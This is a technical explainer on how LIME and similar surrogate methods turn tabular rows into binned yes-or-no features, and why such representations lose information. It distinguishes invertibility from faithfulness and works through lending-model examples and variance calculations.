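# Faithful and invertible interpretable representations in explanations of tabular models

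## How a tabular prediction is explained through simpler features

Tabular data is arranged in rows and columns. Each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column (or feature) holds one property of every case. Features can be numerical, like income, or categorical, like occupation, which takes one of a few named values. A machine learning model for such a table takes in a row and predicts either a number, such as a house price, or the probability of a class, such as the probability that the bank approves the loan.

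Many models that predict well are hard to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that a deep neural network has so many parameters, and such a complicated structure, that even a person who can inspect every coefficient struggles to tell how it made a particular prediction. Often the user cannot inspect the model at all. A black box is a trained model f that an explainer can query, by giving it a row and recording the output, but cannot inspect.

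Even when a model is accurate, its users need to know what drives its predictions. Garreau and von Luxburg retell the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients, probably because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients fastest. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have made them wait. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. Measuring accuracy on that data would not reveal the problem, but listing the columns behind a few predictions probably would.

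A post-hoc method explains a trained model without changing it. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, contrast this with ante-hoc explanation, where the same model both predicts and explains, as when an analyst reads the weights of a linear regression. Post-hoc methods that need only the model's inputs and outputs are model-agnostic, meaning they work for any kind of model. Many of them are also local, meaning they explain the prediction for only one row, called the explained row.

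A common way to explain such a prediction is to fit a surrogate, a simple model g that approximates the black box. A simple model can rarely approximate a complicated one everywhere, so g is usually fitted to be accurate near the explained row. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can matter a great deal across the dataset but hardly at all for one case, or the other way round.

The surrogate also needs features, which need not be the ones that the black box uses. A text classifier may compute its output from word embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode how words are used. An explanation in those numbers would be unreadable, so the surrogate can use the words themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues call this readable set of features an interpretable representation. A map φ converts each original row (or text, or image) into these simpler features. The result is usually a list of ones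 and zeros, where each 1 means that a case shares some readable property with the explained one, and each 0 means that it does not.

### LIME in five steps

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on displaying explanations in right-to-left languages, still describes it as popular, though repeated runs can give different answers. The 2016 paper presents LIME for text and images. The version for tables, described below, came with the public software.

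1. Simplify. LIME cuts each numerical column into bins (intervals) and turns the column into a yes-or-no question: does the value fall in the same bin as the explained row's value? For the explained row every answer is yes.
2. Sample. It generates many variations on the explained row, in which some of the answers change to no. The documentation of LIME's software gives 5,000 as the default number for a table.
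3. Query the black box. It turns each variation back into a full row, because the black box accepts nothing less, and records the prediction.
4. Weight by closeness. A variation counts for less the more of its answers differ from those of the explained row.
5. Fit a linear model. LIME looks for the weights on the yes-or-no features that best reproduce the recorded predictions, with the close variations counting most.

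In symbols, let x_i be the i-th full row, z_i its list of ones and zeros, and π_i its closeness weight. The surrogate is

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_d z_d,

and LIME picks the weights w that minimise

Σ π_i (f(x_i) − g(z_i))² + Ω(g),

where Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple. Ribeiro and colleagues set a maximum number of features with non-zero weight. The default for tables is ridge regression, which puts a mild penalty on large weights.

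The black box f takes the full row x_i as input, while the surrogate g takes only the description z_i. If f depends on something in x_i that z_i does not record, g cannot represent that dependence. The effect either remains as error or gets averaged into the weights.

The user gets a short list of properties and their weights, often drawn as a bar chart with green bars for properties that raise the prediction and red bars for those that lower it. Garreau and von Luxburg show one for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) that predicts house prices in Boston. In their chart, one bar shows that a low value for "lower status population" raised the predicted price. They see much of LIME's appeal in this form of output, because the user learns that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8 is important". With a plainer method, the user would learn only that feature 3 is important.

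### Deleted words and painted-over segments

Text is the simplest case. The description of a document has one entry per distinct word, and every entry is 1 for the original document. Changing an entry to 0 deletes that word. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and removes every occurrence of each. Even here, removal can be defined in more than one way. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes LIME as replacing each removed word with a placeholder for an unknown word.

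Ribeiro and colleagues used the text version on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out posts. For one post, though, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on new web pages about the two subjects.

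"Why Should I Trust You?" also tested LIME against known answers. The test used classifiers trained on product reviews to rely on at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that the sampling and fitting steps work. But the classifiers' inputs and the explanations were both words, so the translation into simpler features lost almost nothing. The result does not carry over to numerical columns, where the translation discards a good deal.

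For images, the simple features are segments, also called superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME independently keeps each segment with probability 1/2 and otherwise paints it over, by default with the segment's own average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). The output is the picture with the most positively weighted segments highlighted, usually five of them. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a neural network's top guess for a photograph of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", and the highlighted segments pointed to the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

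However, painting over a segment does not necessarily remove what was in it. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, took a photograph that a network classified as an Eskimo dog with 84% probability, divided it into 11 segments and painted over all but one. The probability was still 78% with average colours, but fell to 56% with a different random colour for each segment and to 15% with black. All three versions have the same list of ones and zeros, a single 1 and ten 0s, so the prediction depends heavily on the colours chosen to represent a 0. In their larger set of photographs, average colours hid less from the network than any of ten other colourings, and the gap grew as the segments got smaller. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula also suggests that a segment can get a weight near zero, even though the prediction depends on it, if its painted-over version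 looks much like the original.

A given representation also cannot express some things, whatever colour replaces the absent segments. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so no list of present and absent segments can explain the label.

### Why a readable table might need simpler features

Explanations of image and text models need to translate pixels and word embeddings into something people can read, but a table column named "income" is already readable. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a framework for building LIME-like explainers from interchangeable parts, therefore treats the interpretable representation as required for text and images but optional for tables. An analyst can fit the linear surrogate directly to income and debt, and some software does this without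 binning the values first.

A weight on raw income is instead a slope, the change in the prediction per extra thousand earned. Because slopes depend on the units of their columns, Sokol and colleagues warn that a weight per thousand of income can't be compared with a weight per year of age until the columns are rescaled. Yes-or-no features avoid this problem because they all share the same scale, from 0 to 1.

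The more important reason for using ranges is that they show a different effect from the slope. For a column x_1 whose value in the explained row lies between 2 and 7, Sokol and colleagues ask whether having x_1 in that range has a positive or a negative effect on the prediction, compared with having it outside. The slope shows how the prediction would change if the value were slightly higher. These effects can differ. If a medical model assigns high risk to both very low and very high blood pressure, the slope is about zero for a patient in the healthy middle, and a reader might conclude that blood pressure played no part. The range is more informative here because it shows that being in the middle lowers the risk considerably compared with being anywhere else.

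A yes-or-no question could also be about the exact value, but Sokol and Flach show why this works badly for numbers. Suppose a food contains 70 g of sugar per 100 g. The answer to "does it contain exactly 70 g?" is "no" both for a product with no sugar and for pure sugar. A range is closer to how people tend to think, in terms like "high sugar content". It does not solve the problem entirely, because for a middle range, "no" covers values both below and above it.

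### A running example

In this invented example, a lending model receives an applicant's income and debt and returns a probability of approval. The probability depends only on income and is 0.2 below 30 thousand, 0.5 from 30 thousand up to 60 thousand, and 0.8 from 60 thousand upwards. The table has nine rows, one for each combination of the three income ranges and three debt bins.

| Approval probability | Low debt | Middle debt | High debt |
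|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 30 thousand | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Income 30 to 60 thousand | 0.5 | 0.5 (explained row) | 0.5 |
| Income 60 thousand and above | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The whole table makes the right explanation clear. Income determines the prediction, debt contributes nothing, and the applicant in the explained row would do better with a higher income and worse with a lower one. An explainer starts without the table and has to infer this from queries to the model, but this example is close to the best case. The income bins coincide exactly with the steps of the model, so replacing an income by its bin loses nothing that affects the prediction.

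The yes-or-no features lose information that affects the model's prediction. The explained row becomes "income between 30 and 60 thousand: yes; debt in the middle bin: yes". Two other applicants also have middle debt, but one is in the lowest income bin and the other is in the highest. The model gives the first 0.2 and the second 0.8, yet both have the description "income between 30 and 60 thousand: no; debt in the middle bin: yes". A surrogate that receives only this description must return the same number for both, so the representation is not faithful to the model. It is also not invertible, because the description doesn't identify which of the two rows to pass back to the model.

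Some loss is unavoidable, and even desirable, because a description that kept everything would be no simpler than the row. The question is how much of the row, and which parts, the description can leave out before the explanation misleads the reader.

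## What it means for a representation to be invertible and faithful

The yes-or-no description in the lending example was neither invertible nor faithful, and these are separate failings. Sokol and colleagues originally required invertibility. Faithfulness is a weaker condition, and the one a surrogate needs to match the black box.

### One-to-one, onto and bijective maps

A map φ gives each row in a set a code from a target set. Suppose the rows are three applicants, Asha, Ben and Cleo.

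- The map is one-to-one if different rows always get different codes. Numbering the applicants 1, 2 and 3 is one-to-one.
- The map is onto if every code in the target set belongs to at least one row. Labelling Asha and Ben "employed" and Cleo "unemployed" uses both labels, so it is onto. It is not one-to-one, because Asha and Ben share a label.
- The map is bijective if it is both. The numbering is bijective when the target set is {1, 2, 3}. It is not bijective when the target set is {1, 2, 3, 4}, because 4 belongs to nobody.

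A bijective map has an inverse, which takes each code back to its only row. If a map is not one-to-one, some code corresponds to several rows, and the explainer must choose among them. If it is not onto, some code corresponds to no row, so the explainer has no input to give the black box.

A cell is the set of all rows that share a code. The nine rows of the lending example fall into four cells, one for each pair of answers about income and debt. The cells contain one, two, two and four rows. Every code has at least one row, so the map is onto, but three of the four codes are ambiguous because they each have more than one.

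### Why nobody can undo the binning of a number

A representation that maps a continuous column, such as income, to finitely many codes cannot be one-to-one. If there are K codes, at least two of any K + 1 different incomes must share a code. Because the column has infinitely many possible values, at least one code must cover infinitely many of them.

Moving the bin boundaries cannot make the representation invertible, and neither can adding more bins, as long as their number is finite. For example, ten yes-or-no features give 2^10 = 1,024 codes, so any 1,025 different rows include at least two with the same code. Computers store numbers with limited precision, but a standard 64-bit number can still take more than 10^19 values. If these are divided into three bins, at least one bin holds more than 10^18 of them.

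Invertibility does survive in some special cases:

- Strictly increasing rescalings. Converting income from pounds to thousands of pounds, or taking the logarithm of a positive income, always gives a higher result for a higher income. Two incomes can't collide, and the reverse calculation recovers the original.
- Columns with two values. If the explained applicant is a smoker, "same as the explained row: no" can only mean a non-smoker. With d such columns, the yes-or-no features give each of the 2^d possible rows its own code.
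- One-hot codes, if only the valid ones count. A one-hot code has one entry per category, with a 1 for the right category and 0 elsewhere. Three occupations get the codes 100, 010 and 001. The other five strings of three digits describe nobody: 110, for instance, would be a person with two values in a column that allows one.
- A stored lookup table. An explainer that begins with a finite sample of full rows can record which code belongs to which row and look up the row later.

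The lookup table works because the explainer keeps the row, or a pointer to it, next to the code. Sokol and Flach point out that the table cannot help an explainer that has only the code. If someone creates a new code by changing an answer from yes to no, that code has no row recorded with it.

### From "bijection" to "information loss"

In *bLIMEy* (2019), Sokol and colleagues wanted the map from rows to simpler features to be bijective and to have a uniquely defined inverse, to keep unnecessary randomness out of explanations. The second condition is redundant, because every bijective map has exactly one inverse. For the same reason, they contradict themselves when they write that, for tables, "bijection is preserved but the inverse function is ill-defined".

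The claim of invertibility may have been based on the one-hot step, which is invertible on its valid codes, but information is lost earlier, when a number is assigned to a bin. According to the same passage, a binned number has no unique reconstruction, so the mistake is more in the terminology than in the understanding of the software.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, dropped the claim and discussed "non-bijectiveness" under its own heading. They identify two many-to-one steps: the first replaces a number with its bin, and the second replaces the bin with a yes-or-no answer to whether the explained row is also in it. The second step loses no further information if the column has only two bins, but with three or more it merges all the bins that the explained row is not in.

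In the 2024 journal version, Sokol and Flach discuss the same two steps under the heading "Information Loss". They also describe the mapping from codes back to rows as stochastic, since the explainer has to draw values at random. This randomness is separate from the information loss, which is a property of the map φ. A fixed rule, such as always using one particular value for each code, would remove the randomness from this step without recovering any of the lost distinctions.

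### Are the maps for text and images really bijective?

All three papers contrast tables with text and images, for which they describe the correspondence as one-to-one. In the preprint, Sokol and Flach limit this claim to "the scope of a single instance", with the text processing and the colour used to paint over parts of an image fixed in advance, and the claim depends heavily on this restriction.

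"Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so both have the code 111, and the map from sentences to codes is many-to-one over all possible sentences. Sokol and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a parenthetical remark, where the code converts back to a bag of words (a list of words without their order). LIME can rebuild a sentence only because it keeps the original and the position of each word.

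The representation is invertible among altered copies of one document. If the document has d distinct words, each of the 2^d codes keeps a different set of words and so gives a different text. There is a small exception when the software replaces words with a placeholder for an unknown word. If a word was never in the classifier's vocabulary, replacing it doesn't change the classifier's input.

A more serious exception occurs in images when a segment has one uniform colour. Painting the segment over with its average colour then changes nothing, so codes that differ only in that segment produce the same picture. For a picture with 11 segments, two of them uniform, the 2,048 codes produce only 512 different pictures. Perfectly uniform segments are rare in photographs, but nearly uniform ones are common, especially in blurred backgrounds. For a nearly uniform segment, the map is still technically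 one-to-one, but the black box receives almost the same input whether the segment is coded 1 or 0.

Sokol and Flach question a well-known experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME explained a classifier of wolves and Eskimo dogs that relied on snow in the background. They object because painting over snow with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow. This is a fair criticism of the method, but the flaw would tend to hide the influence of snow rather than exaggerate it.

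A table explainer could get the same kind of invertibility by adopting a similar convention, in which "no" for income always means an income of 75 thousand and "no" for debt always means high debt. The four codes in the lending example would then correspond to exactly four rows, but the explainer would never query the black box about an applicant with a low income. Making the representation bijective on the altered copies is easy, but it guarantees nothing about other rows.

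### Faithfulness and the limit on every surrogate

A representation is perfectly faithful to a black box f if f gives the same prediction for all rows in each cell. The less the predictions vary within cells, the more faithful the representation is.

A short proof connects this to surrogates. Suppose some surrogate g matches the black box everywhere, so that g(φ(x)) = f(x) for every row x. If x and x′ are in the same cell, then φ(x) = φ(x′), and therefore

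f(x) = g(φ(x)) = g(φ(x′)) = f(x′).

So f must be constant in every cell. Conversely, if f is constant in every cell, we can define a perfect surrogate g that returns, for each code, the one prediction f makes in that cell.

When f is not constant, it is possible to calculate how well the best surrogate can do. Let cell j contain n_j of the n rows, with average prediction m_j. The surrogate has to return a single number c for the whole cell. Its total squared error in the cell is

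Σ (f(x_i) − c)² = Σ (f(x_i) − m_j)² + n_j (m_j − c)².

Nothing about the surrogate affects the sum on the right. The remaining term is smallest, at zero, when c equals the cell's average. Writing V_j for the variance of f inside cell j and z_j for the cell's code, the mean squared error over all the rows is

Σ (n_j/n) V_j + Σ (n_j/n) (m_j − g(z_j))².

The sum with V_j is the average variance inside cells, and no surrogate's error can be lower than this. The sum with g(z_j) is the surrogate's misfit, which a more flexible surrogate can reduce to zero. LIME's closeness weights change how much each cell counts, but the argument still holds because the weights depend only on the yes-or-no answers, so all rows in a cell have the same weight. For numerical predictions, Sokol and Flach use the same average variance as a score for comparing representations.

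The lending example shows how bad the limit can be.

| Income in the same bin? | Debt in the same bin? | Predictions in the cell | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| No | No | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Six of the nine rows are in cells with variance 0.09, so the least possible error is (6/9) × 0.09 = 0.06. This equals the variance of all nine predictions, so the best surrogate returns 0.5 for everyone and gives income a weight of zero, even though income is the only feature the model uses. The predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 cancel exactly only because they are equally far from 0.5 and equally common. With the bins alone, before the yes-or-no step, the least possible error is zero.

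### Faithful without being invertible

A one-to-one map puts every row in its own cell, where the prediction cannot vary, so invertibility is sufficient for perfect faithfulness. It is not necessary. In the lending example, an income of 31 or 59 thousand cannot be recovered from its bin, but the model treats the two identically. An explainer could also delete the debt column and still have a faithful representation.

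*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives another example, the function f(z) = |z|, whose output stays the same when z changes to −z. Recording only the size of z represents z and −z identically, but the output depends only on the size.

Unlike invertibility, faithfulness also depends on the model. If the bank retrains its model and the step at 30 thousand moves to 40 thousand, the bin from 30 to 60 thousand will contain two different predictions. The bins will then no longer be faithful, although they will be as invertible as before. Whether a representation appears faithful also depends on the rows checked, because the rows of a small sample that fall in a cell can all get the same prediction while other rows in that cell get different ones.

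*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) includes this weaker condition in its definition of an interpretable model. The definition requires a smaller representation Z of the input X that keeps everything relevant to the output Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, so someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. For a black box whose output depends only on the row, this holds exactly when f is constant in every cell, apart from rows that never occur. The definition also calls for Z to carry far less information than X. A one-to-one recoding of a table with finitely many possible rows keeps all the information, so it would not meet this second requirement.

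*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025), which gives an earlier version of the account, calls such a representation a "lossless latent space". The term can mislead, because the representation is lossless only with respect to the task, and even then the equality required is approximate. It may be impossible to recover the original input from it.

In the 2026 paper, Barbiero and colleagues reject traditional feature attribution, including LIME and SHAP, because they say it works in the original input space and doesn't guarantee such a Z. This description is only partly right for LIME, whose surrogate uses a smaller representation. But the missing guarantee is a real problem, because nothing in LIME's procedure checks that predictions agree inside its cells.

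### Three ways for an explanation to go wrong

Faithfulness, fidelity and the truth of an explanation are distinct, and none of them guarantees another. Faithfulness concerns how the representation relates to the black box and doesn't depend on the choice of surrogate. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the black box on a stated set of rows. Whether the explanation is true depends on what the reader takes it to mean, which is usually that the black box relies on the listed properties.

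Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to applicants who have either a job or a mortgage but not both, and 0.2 to everyone else. Each column has two values, so the yes-or-no representation is bijective and perfectly faithful. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear surrogate still returns 0.5 for everyone. A small decision tree using the same features would match the model exactly, so the error comes entirely from the linear surrogate.

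Fidelity can also be perfect when the representation is not faithful. If a sample from the lending example contains no low incomes, the model predicts 0.8 for every applicant outside the middle bin. A surrogate that returns 0.8, minus 0.3 for an income in the middle bin, matches every row in the sample. But it also returns 0.8 for a low earner, for whom the model predicts 0.2.

A surrogate can even match the black box on every realistic row and still mislead. If everyone pays the same share of income in tax and the model uses only income, a surrogate that puts all its weight on tax could give the same outputs. A reader could then wrongly conclude that the model uses tax. Only rows where tax is not that share of income could reveal the difference.

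Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, propose a single measure that covers both the translation and the surrogate. They translate each input into the surrogate's terms, run the surrogate, translate its output back and compare the result with the black box's output. The distance between the models is the lowest average difference that any permitted translation can reach. When there is no translation and the comparison only records whether two class labels agree, the measure reduces to ordinary fidelity.

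Colombini and colleagues allow only translations that never increase the distance between two inputs. Binning a table breaks this rule unless the distance between rows is itself defined through bins, because two incomes a penny apart can fall on different sides of a bin boundary and get codes that differ by a full unit. Their main experiments don't test the translation step. On handwritten digits, a surrogate with 1,710 parameters agreed with a network of 228,010 parameters on 92.4% of images, but both received the same pixels.

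### When the order of translating and predicting makes no difference

Faithfulness can also be defined by comparing two routes to a prediction. One can run the model and then translate its output into the user's terms, or translate the input first and let the user predict from the translation. If both routes always give the same answer, they commute. Barbiero and colleagues defined interpretability this way in 2025, and allowed for partial interpretability when the routes agree for only some inputs.

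Their example is a model that labels digits as even or odd. If the translation describes both a zero and a one as "one", the user cannot reproduce the model's answers. This is the constant-in-cells result again, extended to allow the output to be translated too. If a user cares only whether the approval probability is above 0.5, a cell containing both 0.6 and 0.9 does no harm.

Checking every input is rarely possible. For black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, a full check would need 2^100, or about 10^30, queries. Barbiero and colleagues propose to save work by checking all inputs that share a code at once. This is valid only if the code keeps everything relevant to the prediction, which is what needs checking for a binned table. One pair of rows with the same code and different predictions is enough to disprove perfect faithfulness, but no finite number of agreeing pairs can prove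 it for a continuous column.

Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, work out the closest formal match to binning. Their functions have inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. A simplifying map δ, for example, turns values below 0.5 into 0 and the rest into 1. They call f coherent if

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))) for every x,

so that simplifying the input first makes no difference to the simplified output. This is equivalent to saying that δ(f(x)) is constant in every cell. If f is coherent, two inputs with the same δ(x) must give the same result. In the other direction, x and δ(x) always lie in the same cell, because simplifying a second time changes nothing.

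The function f(x, y) = min(1, x + y) fails the test. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4) both simplify to the code (0, 0), but their outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 simplify to 0 and 1. A rule such as "x is low and y is low" would then explain opposite predictions. The example also contradicts the same paper's remark that coherence at one point carries over to every point with the same code, because only the first of these inputs passes the test.

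Fioravanti and colleagues trained a neural network on this function and tested it on 1,000 points, deliberately concentrated around the region where coherence fails. The network was 88.4% accurate, but the logical rules extracted from it reached a fidelity of only 67.1% for one class and 75.7% for the other. For a coherent function, fidelity was 94.8%. Adding a yes-or-no feature marking the incoherent points raised fidelity to 83.8%. The extra feature is not very informative to a reader, though, because it means only that the ordinary description is insufficient at that point.

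They also prove that, for any repair procedure that makes functions coherent and leaves coherent functions unchanged, there is some pair of functions for which repairing each one and then chaining them gives a different result from chaining them first and repairing the whole. Repairing the explanation of a model stage by stage may therefore produce the wrong explanation of the complete model.

A change of representation can alter an explanation even if it preserves every prediction. If a prediction is proportional to the logarithm of income, a linear surrogate fits it perfectly using log income but not using raw income, although either number determines the other. Proofs that explanations carry over need stronger assumptions. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) gives such a proof for a method that scores pixels by adding up the model's slopes along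 a path from a baseline picture to the explained one. If rotating pictures by 90 degrees never changes the model's output, then rotating both the baseline and the explained picture rotates the scores in the same way. The proof covers only changes that rearrange pixels, so it does not extend to bins.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) measured how much binning a feature can change an explanation. SHAP methods estimate Shapley values, each of which is a feature's average contribution to the prediction over all orders of adding the features. The model predicted from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. Hwang and colleagues then divided age into 12 intervals of equal width and replaced each age with the median in its interval,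 without changing the model or the explainer. The weight fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. In some cases, age's rank changed by as many as 20 positions.

After the change, SHAP explains f(δ(x)), where δ replaces each age with the median of its interval. By the constant-in-cells result, if the model gave the same prediction for all ages within an interval, with the other columns fixed, f(δ(x)) would equal f(x) for every row, and Shapley values calculated exactly from the model's outputs would stay the same. Apart from estimation error, the drop from 0.99 to 0.37 therefore means that the model gives different predictions for some ages in the same interval.

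## From numbers to bins to yes-or-no features

When Hwang and colleagues binned the age column, the model still received twelve different ages. LIME discards more information, because it first replaces each number with a bin (discretisation) and then records only whether the explained row falls in that bin (binarisation). The two steps lose different information, and bin boundaries that suit one can be bad for the other.

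### The two steps in symbols

Suppose a table has d numerical columns. Discretisation divides column j into p bins with boundaries

q_{j,0} < q_{j,1} < … < q_{j,p},

and replaces the value x_j with b_j(x), the number of its bin. Binarisation compares this with the bin of the explained row, written x*:

z_j = 1 if b_j(x) = b_j(x*), and z_j = 0 otherwise.

Categorical columns don't need the first step because their values are already separate. Each value becomes 1 if the category matches and 0 if it does not.

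Sokol and Flach use the example of a column with boundaries at 40 and 80 and an explained value of 70. The values 41 and 79 get a 1 because they fall in the same bin as 70. The values 39 and 200 fall outside that bin and get a 0, although 39 is much closer to 41 than 79 is.

Each combination of bins forms a box in the space of possible rows, so discretising d columns into p bins each produces p^d boxes. Binarisation reduces these to at most 2^d codes. With four bins per column, LIME's default, a table with ten columns has 4^10 = 1,048,576 boxes but at most 2^10 = 1,024 codes.

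Codes cover different numbers of boxes because each "no" could stand for any of p − 1 bins. A code with k noes covers (p − 1)^k boxes. In the ten-column table, this ranges from one box for ten yeses to 3^10 = 59,049 boxes for ten noes. The description is therefore finest around the explained row and gets coarser as more answers change to "no".

Real tables often have fewer bins than the formula gives. If 80% of applicants have no debt, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of debt are all zero, so quartile boundaries leave only two bins, one for zero and one for more than zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also note that a column without enough data can end up with fewer than four bins.

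### Where the lending example loses its information

As the previous section showed, the average variance of the predictions inside cells limits how well any surrogate can do. That variance splits into a part from discretisation and a part from binarisation. Let box k contain n_k of the n rows, with average prediction m_k and variance V_k. Let M_k be the average prediction in the larger cell that box k joins after binarisation. The average variance inside the final cells is then

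Σ (n_k/n) V_k + Σ (n_k/n) (m_k − M_k)².

The sum with V_k is the loss from discretisation, and the sum with M_k is the loss from merging boxes. Neither sum can be negative, so binarisation cannot undo any of the loss from discretisation.

In the lending example, discretisation loses nothing, so the loss of 0.06 calculated earlier comes entirely from merging. Low and high incomes get the same code, 0, and their predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 are each 0.3 away from their average.

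Even with the same model and bins, the loss depends on which applicant the explanation is for. For someone with a low income, "no" covers the predictions 0.5 and 0.8, which are each 0.15 away from their average of 0.65. The loss is therefore (6/9) × 0.15² = 0.015, a quarter of the previous loss.

Worse bins can even give a better description. Suppose we delete the boundary at 30 thousand and explain the middle-income applicant again. Discretisation now mixes predictions of 0.2 and 0.5, which adds an error of 0.015. But with only two income bins, "no" can only mean the other bin, so binarisation adds no error.

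| Explained applicant's income | Income boundaries (thousands) | Lost in discretisation | Lost in binarisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 30 and 60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Low | 30 and 60 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 60 only | 0.015 | 0 | 0.015 |

Anyone who chose boundaries by looking only at the bins would pick 30 and 60 for the middle-income applicant, which would give the worst description in the table.

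Sokol and Flach draw a similar case with two columns and two classes, red and green. Their bins closely follow the border between the classes. But when the row being explained is in the second box from the left, binarisation merges the red box on its left with the two green boxes on its right.

Binarisation suits some models well. If the blood pressure model from the first section predicts a risk of 0.8 at both extremes and 0.2 in between, then for a patient in the middle, "no" always means a risk of 0.8, so merging the two outer bins loses nothing. Merging them does lose information when predictions mostly rise or mostly fall along a column, as one would expect for income in a lending model, and the row being explained is somewhere in the middle.

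### Why more bins can make the description worse

Adding bins usually makes a description more precise when discretisation is the only step. A simple model shows what happens after binarisation. It uses one column, and its predictions rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 across evenly spread rows, so they have a variance of 1/12.

With p bins of equal width, discretisation loses a share 1/p² of this variance. After binarisation, a fraction 1/p of the rows are in the "yes" cell and the rest are in the "no" cell. If the average prediction in the explained row's bin is m, the difference between the two cells accounts for a variance of (m − ½)²/(p − 1). Everything else is lost, which as a share of the total is

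1 − 12 (m − ½)²/(p − 1).

| Number of bins | Share lost in discretisation | Total share lost, explained row in the top bin | Total share lost, explained row in a bin next to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 43.75% | 93.75% |
| 10 | 1% | 73% | 99.7% |

As the bins get narrower, "yes" applies to fewer rows and "no" to almost all of them. With four bins, half of all rows fall in the two middle bins. For these rows, the yes-or-no feature misses about 94% of the variation in a very simple model. These figures count all rows equally, so LIME's closeness weights would change them somewhat.

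The small weight is correct, because being in the second quarter rather than anywhere else makes little difference to the prediction on average. But a reader who sees it will probably conclude that the column hardly matters, when it is the only column the model uses.

Only the boundaries on either side of the explained row's value affect the yes-or-no answers, although LIME also uses the other bins to generate its artificial rows. Sokol and Flach likewise conclude from their analysis of linear surrogates that the boundaries around the explained row matter most and that more than three bins per column are not necessarily beneficial. They recommend using up to three bins and choosing the boundaries with the help of the predictions.

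However, even with only three bins per column, binarisation loses all the variation in the predictions for the middle-income applicant in the lending example.

### One set of bins for every row

By default, LIME computes its bins from the whole training set and uses the same bins for every row it explains. But the useful boundaries for one feature can depend on the row's other values.

Suppose a lender approves low-debt applicants who earn at least 25 thousand and high-debt applicants who earn at least 50 thousand. Income bins shared by both groups need boundaries at 25 and 50 thousand. If the lender refuses a high-debt applicant who earns 40 thousand, the informative comparison is with the high-debt applicants it approves, who earn at least 50 thousand. But a "no" for the feature "income between 25 and 50 thousand" also covers high-debt applicants who earn less than 25 thousand, whom the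 lender refuses too.

If we count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the three income ranges are equally common among high-debt applicants, the average variance inside cells is (2/3) × (1/4), or about 0.17. Without the boundary at 25 thousand, the variance would be zero. This boundary is needed to explain decisions for one group of applicants, but it makes the explanation worse for the other.

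Sokol and Flach compare reusing bins to segmenting one photograph and applying the same outlines to unrelated photographs. In 2020 they wrote that reuse "undermines" the faithfulness of explanations, but in 2024 they wrote only that it might affect faithfulness. The weaker wording is easier to defend because an income of 40 thousand is the same amount of money in every row, whereas a patch in the top left corner can show sky in one photograph and a face in another. Shared bins also let readers compare explanations, because two applicants with the same income get the same range.

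Bins fitted to the neighbourhood of one row lose that consistency. They also need a definition of the neighbourhood and are based on fewer rows. But where the model's thresholds vary from one part of the table to another, no single set of bins will suit every row.

### Boundaries from the data: quartiles

LIME's default boundaries are the quartiles, the three values that divide a column into four bins with roughly a quarter of the rows in each. LIME also offers deciles, which make ten bins. Seldon's *alibi.utils.discretizer module*, part of a Python library of explanation methods called Alibi, also cuts columns at the quartiles by default.

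This approach has practical advantages. It needs no queries to the black box, every bin has a reasonable number of rows, and the bins stay the same when the model changes. But the boundaries depend only on how common the values are, so a step in the model's predictions can fall anywhere inside a bin. If the predictions jump by h at some point in a bin, and a fraction s of the bin's rows lie below the jump, the variance inside the bin is

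s(1 − s) h².

This is largest, at h²/4, when the jump is in the middle.

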